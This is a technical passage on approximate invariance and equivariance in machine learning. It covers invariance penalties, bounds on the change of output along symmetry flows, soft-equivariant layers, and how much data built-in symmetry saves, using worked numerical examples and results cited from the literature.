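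The appropriate size of γ depends on the units of the flow parameter. Measuring a rotation in degrees instead of radians divides (X(f))² by about 3,283, so γ must be larger by the same factor to keep the penalty unchanged. If the penalty covers both rotations and translations, one must also choose how many ångströms count as much as a radian. The rotation field grows with distance from the origin, so for equally steep functions the penalty is stronger farther out. Leen's result suggests a starting value for γ, approximately the variance of the distortions one would use in augmentation.

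Researchers tune the weight of the penalty. In the spring experiment, Otto and colleagues took the largest weight γ that kept the mean squared error on the training data below 10⁻⁴. For the pendulum, they used 10⁻⁴ with small candidate groups and 10⁻⁸ with the largest. In the regression with four-vectors, Hebbar and colleagues found that the error on unboosted test data depended little on the weight over a wide range, but that weights above 100 made every model worse. The data loss alone may therefore be of little help in choosing the weight until the penalty is already too strong.

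A penalty can also make optimisation harder. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* proves, only for networks without activation functions, that the penalty creates additional points where the gradient is zero. All such points except the global optimum are saddles, from which a downhill direction still exists, so they can slow training but there are no other local minima where it could get stuck. As γ grows, the optimum moves continuously towards the solution that hard-wired invariance would give.

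## What a small penalty guarantees

At any finite penalty weight, the trained network's output usually still changes somewhat along the orbits. The penalty measures the rate of this change, X(f), at the training inputs. Users want to know how much the output can change when an input rotates through a finite angle, including inputs outside the training set.

### From a rate to a total change

The rate of change of f along the flow is X(f), so integrating it gives the total change:

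f(Ψ(t, p)) − f(p) = ∫ X(f)(Ψ(s, p)) ds, with s running from 0 to t.

The integral, and so the change in the output, is at most t times the largest value of |X(f)| on the path. To limit this change, a bound on |X(f)| must hold along the whole path, not only at p.

The function f = r² + δx, where r² = x² + y² and δ is small, is almost invariant under planar rotation. The r² term is invariant and X(x) = −y, so X(f) = −δy, which is at most δr in size on the circle of radius r. A turn of at most π radians takes any point on the circle to any other, so this bounds the change in f by πδr. The true maximum is 2δr, between (r, 0) and (−r, 0).

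At radius 5 with δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.157 and the true maximum is 0.1. At radius 500, they are 15.7 and 10. Both grow in proportion to the radius because the same rotation moves a point farther from the centre a greater distance.

The bound exceeds the true maximum because it uses the value δr for |X(f)| throughout the half turn, although |X(f)| reaches δr only at the top and bottom of the circle. No multiple of the largest rate smaller than π works for all functions. Consider a function that rises at a constant rate round half the circle and falls at the same rate round the other half, with its corners rounded to make it smooth. The less the corners are rounded, the closer its change over the half turn gets to π times its largest rate.

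The argument assumes that the transformation follows the flow exactly. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) studies transformations of a network's weights that should leave its loss unchanged, and proves a bound for maps that follow their generators only approximately. Besides the term from X(f), the bound includes the error at the start of the path and the map's deviation from the generators' motion weighted by the slope of the loss. Rotating a digital image has the same problem, because interpolating between pixels only approximates a rotation.

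### The average change

Training lowers the mean square of X(f), which does not limit its value at any single point. But there is a version of the bound for averages. Squaring the integral and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(f(Ψ(t, p)) − f(p))² ≤ t ∫ (X(f)(Ψ(s, p)))² ds.

We now average both sides over inputs p from the data distribution. If the flow leaves this distribution unchanged, then Ψ(s, p) has the same distribution as p, so the average of the integrand is the mean square of X(f) for every s. The right-hand side becomes t² times that mean square. Taking square roots shows that the root-mean-square change is at most t times the root mean square of X(f).

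The proof uses the invariance of the distribution only to replace the average over the moved points Ψ(s, p) with the average over the original points p. Without invariance, the bound involves X(f) at the moved points, where it may not have been measured. If moving the data never makes any region more than C times as probable as before, a weaker bound still holds, larger by a factor of √C. No finite C exists for photographs that are all upright.

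Some symmetries leave no probability distribution unchanged. For example, if a distribution on the plane were unchanged by every sideways shift, all vertical strips of width 1 would have the same probability, and since there are infinitely many such strips, their probabilities could not add up to 1. For rotations, an invariant distribution is easy to get. Since the penalty doesn't use targets, one can turn each input by a uniformly random angle before computing X(f), and the bound then holds on average over the turned inputs.

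A bound on the average change in output still permits large changes at a few inputs. The output can change by more than ten times the root-mean-square change on at most 1% of inputs, but the bound does not identify which ones.

### Closed orbits and Wirtinger's inequality

The bounds so far grow with t, although a full turn returns every point to its start. Wirtinger's inequality takes this into account. For a smooth function on a closed orbit that the flow completes in time T,

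variance over the orbit ≤ (T/2π)² × mean of (X(f))² over the orbit.

For planar rotation T is 2π, so the factor is 1. The proof uses the split into waves from the previous section. A wave that repeats k times per turn contributes k² times as much to the mean squared derivative as to the variance, and k² is at least 1. For g = x + y² on the circle of radius 5, the mean squared derivative is 325 and the variance is 90.625. The two sides are equal when the only wave has k = 1, as for r² + δx.

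The same split improves the average bound. Turning a wave by an angle t changes it by 2|sin(kt/2)| times its root mean square, and |sin(kt/2)| is at most k|sin(t/2)|. On uniformly rotated data, the root-mean-square change is therefore at most 2 sin(t/2) times the root mean square of X(f), for t up to π. This replaces the arc length t on a unit circle with the chord length 2 sin(t/2). For r² + δx with δ = 0.01 at radius 5, X(f) has a root mean square of 0.0354. After a quarter turn, the arc bound is 0.0555 and the chord bound is 0.05, which equals the actual change.

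Rotations of space have three generating fields, and a function's mean squared derivatives along them over an orbit add up to at least twice its variance over the same orbit. The function z on the unit sphere reaches this bound, because its variance is 1/3 and its mean squared derivatives along the three fields are 0, 1/3 and 1/3.

The factor (T/2π)² also corrects for the speed of the field. If a field takes ten times as long to go round the same circle, the mean squared derivative is 100 times smaller and the factor is 100 times larger. A penalty value therefore gives no limit on the variance unless T, the time the flow takes to go round, is also known.

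If the orbits do not close, there may be no such inequality. Under sideways translation, sin(0.01x) never changes faster than 0.01 per unit of distance, yet it rises from −1 to 1 over a distance of about 314. The double rotation with rates 1 and √2 has the same problem, even though its orbits stay within a bounded region. Along that flow, cos(29θ₂ − 41θ₁) changes at a rate of at most 29√2 − 41, or about 0.012, but it can go from 1 to −1 in about 258 units of time. Every continuous invariant of this flow depends only on the two radii, so this function is far from any invariant. Suitable larger whole numbers give even smaller rates.

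### Why finitely many samples are not enough

All these bounds depend on X(f) along whole orbits or on its average over a whole distribution, but training evaluates it at only finitely many inputs. Adding to f any function whose derivatives are zero at those inputs leaves the penalty unchanged, so a network can have zero penalty on its training data and still change along the orbits between those points. Unlike invariant features, a penalty therefore does not guarantee invariance.

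Extending the guarantee to other points requires a limit on how quickly X(f) varies. If X(f) changes by at most L per unit of distance and every input lies within a distance η of some sample, then |X(f)| is everywhere at most its largest value on the samples plus Lη. For r² + δx with δ = 0.01, L is 0.01, so if every input is within 0.1 of a sample, |X(f)| can exceed its largest sampled value by at most 0.001.

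However, the penalty does not limit L, and a flexible network can make it large. Covering the inputs also becomes impractical in high dimensions. About 158 points are enough to come within 0.1 of every point on a circle of radius 5, but a grid with ten points along each side of a ten-dimensional cube has ten billion points.

Testing on new inputs gives a weaker, statistical guarantee. If none of 3,000 new random inputs has |X(f)| above some threshold, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.1% of inputs from the same distribution do. The inputs must be new because training has already pushed X(f) down on the training inputs. The guarantee covers only the distribution the new inputs came from, so a check on upright images gives no information about rotated ones.

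### When the field is an estimate

The bounds change again if X itself comes from data. The theorem of Shaw and colleagues on estimated fields, described earlier, limits the change in a true function f over flow time t to λεt when the estimated field X̂ annihilates an estimate f̂ within ε of f. Since X̂(f̂) = 0,

X̂(f) = X̂(f − f̂).

The proof needs the largest value of X̂(f − f̂) to be at most λ times the largest value of f − f̂. As noted earlier, no nonzero field meets this condition for every smooth function.

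For example, let X̂ be the rotation field and, away from the origin, let f̂ = r² and f = r² + 0.01 sin(1000θ). The two functions differ by at most 0.01, but X̂(f) = 10 cos(1000θ), whose maximum is 1,000 times as large. Shaw and colleagues suggest enforcing the condition by giving the field polynomial coefficients of limited degree and size. The rotation field's coefficients already have degree 1, so this does not help.

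Restricting the functions does help. By Bernstein's inequality, a polynomial of degree d on a circle changes per radian by at most d times its largest absolute value there. For example, if f and f̂ are both polynomials of degree at most 4, the theorem holds for rotation with λ = 4.

Another bound needs no assumption about slopes. Because the estimate f̂ is exactly constant along the estimated flow and f is within ε of f̂ at both ends of the path, f changes by at most 2ε, however long the path. In the sin(1000θ) example, the change reaches this limit of 0.02 after a turn of π/1000. When the original theorem applies, its bound λεt is smaller only for t below 2/λ, which is half a radian for λ = 4.

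Neither bound shows that the estimated field is close to the true one. If f ranges from −1 to 1 and the estimate of f is the constant zero, then ε = 1 and every field annihilates the estimate. The bound of 2 then holds for any transformation, since f can never change by more than 2. Both bounds also require the estimate of f to be accurate at the points the estimated flow reaches, which may lie outside the region with data.

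### How close training comes to exact invariance

The guarantees above apply to a network that has already been trained. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* analyses training with the penalty for networks without activation functions. Such a network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, which is the same as multiplying by a single matrix W. The rank of W is at most the width r of the narrowest layer. The loss is the squared error plus λ‖WG‖², where G is a matrix chosen so that WG = 0 exactly when W is invariant. For a continuous symmetry, G contains the generators.

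This penalty acts on the weights, so it does not depend on a finite sample of inputs. At every input, it bounds the rate of change under the symmetry, and the bound is proportional to both the size of the penalty and the input's length.

A single output shows what a finite weight does. Let the inputs x, y and z be uncorrelated with unit variance, let the symmetry be rotation about the z-axis, and let the best fit without a penalty be 3x + 2z. The penalised solution is

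3x/(1 + λ) + 2z.

The hard-wired solution is 2z. The penalised solution approaches 2z as λ grows, but its coefficient of x is still 0.03 at λ = 99 and is not zero for any finite λ.

The earlier result that the best solution moves continuously towards the hard-wired one as λ grows is also stated for several outputs and a rank limit, provided that a certain matrix has full rank for every λ, but that condition is not quite enough for continuity. Suppose there are four uncorrelated inputs x, y, z and u of unit variance, the symmetry rotates x and y, and the best fits for three outputs are 2x, z and u/2. If W can have rank only 1, the network can fit only one of the three. For λ below 3, it does best to fit the first output, shrunk to 2x/(1 + λ). Above 3, the penalty makes the second output the better choice, so the solution jumps from 0.5x in the first output to z in the second.

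The jump happens where two singular values of the matrix in the proof cross, the smallest one kept under the rank limit and the largest one discarded. If these two values differ for every λ, the solution changes continuously with λ. An exact crossing requires a special alignment between the data and the symmetry, as in this example, but a near-crossing can make the solution change rapidly over a small range of λ.

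The extra saddle points described earlier appear with the penalty only if d is less than m, where d is the dimension of the space of invariant linear functions and m is the smaller of the numbers of inputs and outputs. The paper counts the critical points as the number of ways to choose r items from m with the penalty, and from d with hard-wired invariance. With d = 4, m = 10 and r = 2, these are 45 and 6. The hard-wired problem has at most m nonzero singular values to choose from, so the penalty adds no critical points if d is at least m.

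In the paper's own experiment, d is larger. The network classifies handwritten digits from 0 to 8 in 14 × 14 pixel images, with quarter turns as the symmetry (9 is left out because it resembles a rotated 6). It has 196 inputs, 5 hidden units and 9 outputs, so m is 9, while d is 49. Both problems have 126 critical points, so the penalty adds none.

In training on 1,000 images, the non-invariant part of W otherwise behaved as expected. With data augmentation it grew and then shrank towards zero, and with a penalty it levelled off above zero. At a suitable λ, accuracy on rotated copies was still very similar for augmentation, the penalty and hard-wiring. The theorem that augmentation and hard-wiring share an optimum depends on the squared error and the linear network. According to the paper, it generally fails for other losses or richer models.

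### Layers with a limit on their error

The architecture can also limit the error. In *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026) restrict a layer's weights so that training cannot make it depart too far from symmetry. Let A be the matrix that generates the symmetry on the layer's input x, and let the layer compute w·x. Along the symmetry's flow, the output changes at the rate w·Ax, or (Aᵀw)·x. Rahman and colleagues compute the singular value decomposition of A and restrict w to combinations of the left singular vectors whose singular values are below a cut-off b. Then Aᵀw is at most b times as long as w.

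With b close to zero only exactly invariant weights remain, and a large b removes the restriction. For any compact, connected group, they bound the change in the output, divided by the lengths of w and x, by

b√n · R + ε′,

where n is the number of generating fields, R is the largest amount of transformation (π for planar rotation) and ε′ is the error of a first-order approximation. They do not give a value for ε′.

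When the transformations preserve the length of x, as rotations do, integrating along the flow bounds the change in output without ε′. The output never changes faster than b times the product of the lengths of w and x, so after a turn of t it has changed by at most bt times that product.

Suppose the input is the brightness around a ring, written as a sum of waves. A wave that repeats k times per turn has singular value k, so b = 1.5 keeps the constant and the wave with k = 1. For a rotation of 30 degrees (0.524 radians), the bound is 0.785 and the actual worst case is 0.518. For all rotations, the bound is 1.5π, or about 4.7. But any layer satisfies a bound of 2, because x and its rotated copy have the same length. A layer that keeps any non-invariant wave needs b above 1, so its bound over all rotations exceeds π. The guarantee is therefore informative only for small rotations or exactly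 invariant layers.

The guarantee also applies to only one linear layer at a time, and later layers can magnify the error. For whole networks, the evidence is experimental. Rahman and colleagues inserted their layers into models already trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and then trained the models further. They measured the invariance error as the average divergence between the predicted probabilities for an image and a copy rotated by up to 30 degrees.

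| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy on rotated images | Invariance error (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.67% → 82.28% | 77.29% → 80.56% | 0.36 → 0.15 |
| DINOv2 | 84.27% → 85.31% | 82.82% → 84.44% | 0.13 → 0.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.91% → 77.96% | 75.12% → 75.52% | 0.24 → 0.11 |

The invariance error fell by more than half for each model, with no loss of accuracy. A separate test on dividing images into labelled regions compared a sharp cut-off with a smooth one, which shrinks the directions above b instead of removing them. The smooth cut-off scored 74.8 against 73.9 and also had the lower error. However, the bound with b does not apply to a layer with a smooth cut-off, because the layer can still learn weights that lie mostly in the shrunken directions.

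### Approximate invariance by averaging

Averaging a network's output over only some of the transformations is another way to reach approximate invariance. In *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2025) consider a finite group and average the output over a fixed set of its elements with fixed weights. They prove that exact invariance can require every element of the group, while for approximate invariance a number proportional to the logarithm of the group's size is enough.

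For the group of N equally spaced rotations, averaging over some of them multiplies each wave in the output by a number. Exact invariance requires this multiplier to be zero for every wave that the full average would remove. If the functions to be averaged include all such waves, the only solution is equal weight on all N rotations. Approximate invariance requires only that each multiplier be small. With n randomly chosen rotations, the squared multipliers are about 1/n on average. Keeping all N − 1 squared multipliers below ε takes a number of rotations proportional to (log N)/ε.

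The number of transformations needed for exact invariance therefore depends on which functions one has to average. Tahmasebi and Weber assume that every element of the group other than the identity changes some function in the class, and they enlarge the class with products of its functions up to a sufficiently high degree. A smaller class can need far fewer transformations. The function g = x + y² has waves only at k = 1 and k = 2, and averaging over three turns of 120 degrees removes both. Starting from (3, 4), the three values are 19, −4.61 and 23.11, and their average is 12.5, the exact orbit average. Averaging over d + 1 equally spaced rotations makes any polynomial of degree d in the plane exactly invariant under every rotation.

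The logarithmic bound holds without either of those assumptions, but its constants matter for small groups. Suppose a random set of elements must have at least a 50% chance of cutting the mean squared variation over the group to a tenth. For a group of 100 rotations, the proof requires 161 elements, which is more than the group contains. For the reorderings of 20 points, it requires 1,168 elements out of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

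The logarithm is also necessary for some groups. Flipping the signs of d numbers in all possible combinations gives a group of 2ᵈ elements. For any set of fewer than d of these elements, there is a subset of the numbers whose product they all leave unchanged, so averaging over them does not reduce that product's variation.

The guarantee is an average over inputs, and it assumes an invariant input distribution for the same reason as the average bound on the penalty. Tahmasebi and Weber show that the reduction in the number of group elements does not carry over to the worst case. For one fixed function with limited slopes, the number of elements that is enough to ensure a small error at every input depends on the size of the input space, not on the group. If the same set of elements has to work for every function with limited slopes, the number can be proportional to the size of the group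 even at a single input.

Their theorem covers only finite groups, and they leave infinite ones as an open problem. For planar rotation, the argument with waves still works if the output contains only waves up to some frequency k, with log k replacing the logarithm of the group's size.

Tahmasebi and Weber present the gap as a reason why approximate symmetry may be preferable in practice. But they count how many times a trained model must run on transformed inputs, not how hard it is to train a model to be approximately invariant. A network trained with a penalty runs once per input, and so does a network with invariant features, which is exactly invariant without averaging.

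## What invariance gains in data and costs in expressiveness

An invariant model cannot fit any part of a function that varies along the orbits. If the true function has no such part, the model loses nothing and has less to learn from the data. Otherwise, it keeps an error that more data will not remove. Averaging a function over each orbit gives its invariant part, and the remainder is the part the model cannot fit. This split makes both the gain and the error computable.

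### The orbit average and the remainder

A function f is the sum of its orbit average f̄ and a remainder f⊥ = f − f̄. For the earlier example g = x + y², the average is r²/2 and the remainder is x + (y² − x²)/2.

*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) proves that if the input distribution is invariant, the remainder is orthogonal to every invariant function, meaning that their product averages to zero over the inputs. For rotation, an invariant function is constant on each circle, and the remainder averages to zero there. An invariant distribution gives equal weight to all points of a circle, so the product averages to zero on each circle and therefore over all inputs.

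Now let the target s be invariant. The error f − s is the sum of f̄ − s, which is invariant, and f⊥. The cross term averages to zero, so

mean of (f − s)² = mean of (f̄ − s)² + mean of (f⊥)².

Averaging the model over the orbits removes the second term and leaves the first unchanged. On the circle of radius 5 with a target of 25, g has a mean squared error of 246.875 and its orbit average has one of 156.25. The difference, 90.625, is the remainder's mean square computed earlier. The same identity shows that f̄ is the closest invariant function to f.

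How much this helps in practice depends on how large the remainder is after training. Elesedy and Zaidi point out that earlier theory gave only upper bounds on the error, which left open the possibility that ordinary training finds a nearly invariant function by itself. They calculate the gain exactly for linear regression by least squares. The inputs are d independent normal variables of unit variance, and the target is an invariant linear function plus noise of variance σ². If the invariant linear functions form a space of dimension d₀, and the number of examples n exceeds d + 1, averaging the fitted model lowers its expected error by

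σ²(d − d₀)/(n − d − 1).

For rotation about the z-axis in three dimensions, z is the only invariant linear function, so d = 3 and d₀ = 1. With 24 examples, the ordinary fit has an expected error of 3σ²/20 = 0.15σ², and averaging removes 0.10σ² of it. With fewer examples than input dimensions, a different formula applies, and averaging can lower the error even when the data contain no noise.

### When the inputs are not invariant

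Photographs of coffee mugs mostly show them upright, so an upright mug is a more likely input than a rotated copy. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) calls this distributional symmetry breaking and shows that the previous result can then fail, even if the labels are exactly invariant.

Suppose the true function in the three-dimensional regression is z, and the inputs x and z have correlation 0.95. The data then determine the sum of the two coefficients well but their individual values poorly. Least squares might return 3z − 2x, which is nearly right on these data because x is close to z. Averaging over rotations removes the −2x and leaves 3z, which is three times the true function.

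For a correlation of ρ, the formula of Lawrence and colleagues gives an expected error after averaging of σ²/((1 − ρ²)(n − 4)). With ρ = 0.95 and 24 examples, this is 0.51σ², compared with 0.15σ² for the ordinary fit. In this example, averaging increases the expected error whenever ρ exceeds about 0.82, and the error after averaging grows without limit as ρ approaches 1.

Using z as the only input from the start avoids the problem. The expected error is then σ²/(n − 2), or 0.045σ² here, whatever the correlation. Lawrence and colleagues prove that this always helps in unregularised linear regression with more examples than inputs. For linear models, full augmentation gives the same solution.

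When there are more inputs than examples, using only the invariant inputs can increase the error. Consider 100 examples and 400 independent inputs, of which 125 are invariant, with noise of variance 1 and a true coefficient vector of length 1. Their asymptotic formula gives an error of about 4.2 for a fit that uses only the invariant inputs and 1.1 for a fit that uses all 400. The first error is larger because a fit that passes through every data point is most sensitive to noise when it has barely more inputs than examples. Regularising the coefficients would reduce this effect. A second result is that augmentation can give a larger error than ordinary training when a few invariant features are strongly correlated with non-invariant ones, because it makes the correlated non-invariant features unusable.

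Lawrence and colleagues also propose a test for how far a dataset is from invariance. They train a classifier to tell original inputs from randomly rotated ones. If the distribution is invariant, the classifier's accuracy cannot exceed 50%. It reached 98.3% on QM9 (about 133,000 small molecules) and 93.9% on ModelNet40 (computer-designed objects in 40 categories). Even so, the effect of building the symmetry into the network or teaching it through training differed between datasets. The scores below are for test data in their original orientation.

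| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Augmented training | Equivariant network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, accuracy | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| MNIST handwritten digits, accuracy | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| QM7b molecules, error in dipole moment (10⁻³ atomic units) | 100 | 52 | 41 |

The symmetry was quarter turns for the digits and rotation in space for the other two. Lawrence and colleagues' explanation is that orientation sometimes carries information about the label. From the orientation of a ModelNet40 object alone, they could predict its category with 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation. On the QM9 properties they tested, orientation reduced the prediction error by only 2% to 5%. This signal is small even for ModelNet40, so it may not account for the whole loss of 16 points.

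Symmetry may also help with molecules because their small parts are oriented more evenly than whole molecules. When Lawrence and colleagues cut the QM9 molecules into local neighbourhoods, the classifier's accuracy fell to 65.9%. They hypothesise that a network that computes its features from such neighbourhoods would therefore benefit from rotation symmetry, even though the molecules themselves arrive aligned.

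### How many examples invariance saves

The linear formulas count coefficients. For smooth nonlinear functions, we can count the regions that the data must cover. Divide a D-dimensional input space into cells of width h and estimate the function separately in each. If the function has s derivatives, a suitable polynomial in each cell leaves a squared error of about h²ˢ. The number of examples per cell is proportional to nhᴰ, so noise adds an error proportional to 1/(nhᴰ). Narrow cells reduce the first error and increase the second. Choosing h to make them equal gives a total error proportional to

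n^(−2s/(2s + D)).

The training data for an invariant model needs to cover only the orbit space. Tahmasebi and Jegelka prove in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) that the error of invariant kernel regression, which predicts from the targets of similar training inputs, falls at a rate that depends on the dimension of the orbit space, and that no method has a better worst-case rate. The result covers smooth actions of compact groups, including continuous ones, on compact spaces.

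A finite group of N transformations leaves the dimension D unchanged but divides the volume to be covered by N, which has the same effect as having N times as many examples. A continuous group reduces D. For example, a function on a sphere that is invariant to rotation about an axis depends only on height, so D falls from 2 to 1. If the function has two derivatives, the error falls with the number of examples n as n^(−4/5) instead of n^(−2/3). Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 takes 316 examples instead of 1,000, and an error of 0.0001 takes 100,000 instead of a million. The saving grows with the accuracy required, whereas a finite group never saves more than a factor of N.

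*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the effective gain from a finite group approaches the group's size N only as the number of samples n grows. Functions on a circle illustrate why. Up to frequency 10, they are combinations of 21 waves: a constant, plus a sine and a cosine for each frequency. If the group consists of 100 equally spaced rotations, only the constant is invariant, so there are 21 times fewer coefficients to estimate. Up to frequency 1,000, 21 of the 2,001 waves are invariant, so the factor is about 95. If the group contains all rotations, only the constant is ever invariant, so the factor grows without limit as higher frequencies are included.

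Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, measured the gain on a synthetic task whose answer depends on the median, spread and range of a list of numbers, but not on their order. For lists of 32 numbers and 1,000 training examples, a model that ignores order reached 97.8% accuracy and an unconstrained model reached 70.8%. With 100,000 examples, they reached 99.3% and 81.0%. For lists of 8 numbers, the same increase in data narrowed the gap from 12.1 points to 2.7. Reordering is a discrete symmetry, but the results agree with the theory that the gain is larger for larger groups and shrinks with more data.

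### A nearly invariant target on the disk

All these gains assume that the target is exactly invariant. To see what happens otherwise, let the inputs be uniform on the unit disk and the target be

r² + ax + noise of variance σ²,

where the r² term is known and a is not. The term ax breaks the rotation symmetry.

The best invariant model is r², because x averages to zero around every circle centred on the origin. Its error is the mean of (ax)². On the unit disk the mean of r² is 1/2, and by symmetry x² accounts for half of it, so the error is a²/4 however much data the model is trained on.

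An unconstrained model r² + bx can estimate a by least squares. The estimate â has variance σ² divided by the sum of the xᵢ², which is about n/4, so its variance is about 4σ²/n. An error of b − a in the coefficient contributes (b − a)²/4 to the prediction error, so the expected prediction error is about σ²/n. The invariant model therefore has the lower error when

a²/4 < σ²/n, or n < 4σ²/a².

With σ = 1 and a = 0.2, the two models perform equally well at 100 examples. With fewer examples, ignoring the real effect works better than estimating it.

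An invariance penalty gives models between these two. As with r² + δx earlier, the derivative of r² + bx along the rotation field is −by, and the mean of its square is b²/4. Up to a constant, the training loss is

(b − â)²/4 + γb²/4.

Its minimum is at b = â/(1 + γ), the same shrinkage as in the linear example of the previous section.

Write q for the factor 1/(1 + γ). The expected prediction error has a part from shrinking the true coefficient and a part from noise:

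(1 − q)² · a²/4 + q² · σ²/n.

It is smallest when q = (a²/4)/(a²/4 + σ²/n), which corresponds to

γ = 4σ²/(na²).

The best penalty weight is therefore inversely proportional to the amount of data. The table gives the expected errors, in thousandths, for σ = 1 and a = 0.2.

| Examples | Invariant model | No penalty | Best γ | Error with best γ | Error with γ fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 40 | 4 | 8.0 | 12.5 |
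| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 400 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 1,600 | 10 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 2.7 |

The penalty with the best γ beats both the unconstrained and the invariant model in every row, and its advantage is largest when those two are equally good. Comparing the error formula with σ²/n shows that a fixed γ helps below (4σ²/a²)(2 + γ)/γ examples, which is 300 for γ = 1, and does harm above that number. If a is zero, so that the symmetry is exact, no γ does harm in this example, and the invariant model is best for any n.

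The formula for the best γ requires a, which is unknown, so in practice one would choose γ by the error on held-out data. At a = 0.2, including the term ax lowers the mean squared error by 0.01, but noise makes the difference between the two models' squared errors vary across examples, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. It therefore takes about 1,600 held-out examples for the improvement to reach two standard errors, although 100 training examples are enough to make the term worth fitting.

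### Approximate and mistaken symmetry

Petrache and Trivedi analyse the same trade-off for general models in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023). More symmetry in the model reduces the error from limited data, but a mismatch between the model's symmetry and the data's adds error. Their bounds also cover sets of transformations that do not form a group, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees. They give conditions under which the best model departs from symmetry as much as the data does. In the disk example, the two match only as n goes to infinity. At any finite n the best coefficient is a/(1 + γ) on average, so the best model is more symmetric than the target.

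If the symmetry is badly wrong, the permanent error can be large. An invariant regression model has a mean squared error of at least the target's average variance within orbits, which is a²/4 for the disk. An invariant classifier must give one answer for a whole orbit, so on each orbit it misclassifies at least the share of inputs that do not have the most common label. If 6s and 9s were equally common and exact rotations of each other, it would misclassify at least half of them. The effect is smaller on real handwriting, as the equivariant network above lost only 0.8 points on MNIST.

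Karim and Chlon measure the loss of expressiveness by description length, the number of bits needed to write down a model plus those needed to encode the data with its help. Restricting a model to invariant functions shortens the first part by a fixed amount. If an input's position on its orbit carries information about the target, the restriction also lengthens the second part by a fixed amount per example, so the added length grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds the saving. The disk example fits this account when the noise is normally distributed. Ignoring ax adds a²/(8σ²) = 0.005 nats per example (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The invariant model saves the roughly half a nat in total needed to estimate the coefficient, and the two amounts are equal at 100 examples.

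They also found that an invariance penalty helped a robot world model with a small training set but hurt it slightly with a larger one. The model predicts a future camera view from the current view and the commands sent to the robot. The commands can be written as absolute joint positions or as offsets from the current position. The prediction should be the same for both, so the penalty is the disagreement between the two predictions. The score is the rank of the true future view among 384 candidates, so lower is better. With a penalty weight of 256, the rank improved by 6.59 places with 150 training examples and worsened by 0.38 with 1,200.

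The reversal goes in the direction the disk example predicts, but it probably has a different cause. Given the current position, each way of writing the commands can be reconstructed almost perfectly from the other, so the symmetry is close to exact. The cost more likely comes from the network, since a small network may predict less well when it must also make its two answers agree. Karim and Chlon's cost per example includes such limits of the model. The evidence is limited. The orbit has only two members, the final loss is small, and each result averages three training runs, so Karim and Chlon draw conclusions only about the direction of the effects.

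Enforcing an exact symmetry can also require a larger network. A wide enough network on separating invariant features loses no invariant function, as an earlier section showed, but constraining every layer can make a network of a given width less expressive. *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025) analyses this loss and how a larger network makes up for it. For example, the function |x₁| + … + |x₁₀| has a discrete symmetry, since it does not change when all ten signs flip together. Because |x| = 2 max(x, 0) − x, an ordinary network with one hidden layer of units of the form max(w·x + b, 0) needs only twelve units, one for each coordinate and two for their sum. If the hidden layer must also respect the symmetry, each unit with weights w needs a partner with weights −w, and the network needs twenty units.

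### Symmetry-breaking inputs in jet tagging

Jet tagging, the task of identifying which particle produced a jet, is a large-scale example of approximate symmetry. Real detectors break Lorentz symmetry, leaving only rotations about the beam and boosts along it for jets.

Favaro, Gerhartz and colleagues (2026), in *Lorentz-Equivariance without Limitations*, compare different degrees of symmetry within one architecture. A small equivariant network computes a reference frame for each particle, and an ordinary transformer then processes the particles' features in those frames, which amounts to canonicalising each particle separately. They reduce the symmetry either by fixing some axes of the frames in advance or by keeping the frames fully adjustable and giving the network extra inputs that are not Lorentz-invariant, such as the beam direction. The second method corresponds to adding x to r² as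 an input on the disk.

They trained each version on JetClass, which contains 100 million simulated jets in ten classes.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 0.855 |
| Full Lorentz symmetry | 0.856 |
| Frames fixed to keep rotations of space only | 0.859 |
| Frames fixed to keep rotations about the beam only | 0.862 |
| Frames fixed to keep rotations about the beam and boosts along it | 0.863 |
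| Adjustable frames with symmetry-breaking inputs | 0.864 |

Full symmetry gave almost no improvement relative to the variation between runs, which is up to about 0.001. Among the versions with fixed frames, the one that kept exactly the symmetry of the data did best, as Petrache and Trivedi's theory would suggest. Versions with symmetry-breaking inputs did slightly better still. Favaro and colleagues suggest this is because the network can learn how much to rely on those inputs for different kinds of jet.

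The accuracy was also 0.864 when the extra inputs broke all of the symmetry, so exact invariance cannot be what improved it. The likelier cause is the way the network represents and exchanges vectors between frames. The ordinary transformer also has some symmetry, because its inputs are already invariant under rotations about the beam and boosts along it.

### Do large models need built-in symmetry?

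If a network can learn a symmetry from data, the advantage of building it in should shrink as datasets grow. Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026), in *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, call the choice between building symmetry in and learning it from augmented data an "ongoing debate". Berndt and Stühmer name AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of the structures of proteins and other molecules, as the most prominent sign of a return to networks without built-in symmetry. They give several reasons for this. Unconstrained networks can use more flexible features and may be easier to optimise, and many equivariant networks rely on special products that run more slowly on current hardware than ordinary matrix multiplication. Orb-v3, which learns rotation symmetry with the help of a penalty, is part of the same trend.

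Dong and colleagues give theoretical support for learning the symmetry from augmented data. They study Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights, and allow the prior distribution to favour non-invariant functions. When the data are augmented with all transformations of a finite group, the trained model's error exceeds the best achievable by at most C/N, where C measures how poorly the prior fits the best solutions and N is the number of augmented examples. The effect of any initial preference for non-invariant functions therefore disappears as the data grow. The theorem assumes that training finds the optimum, and N counts every transformed copy as a full example.

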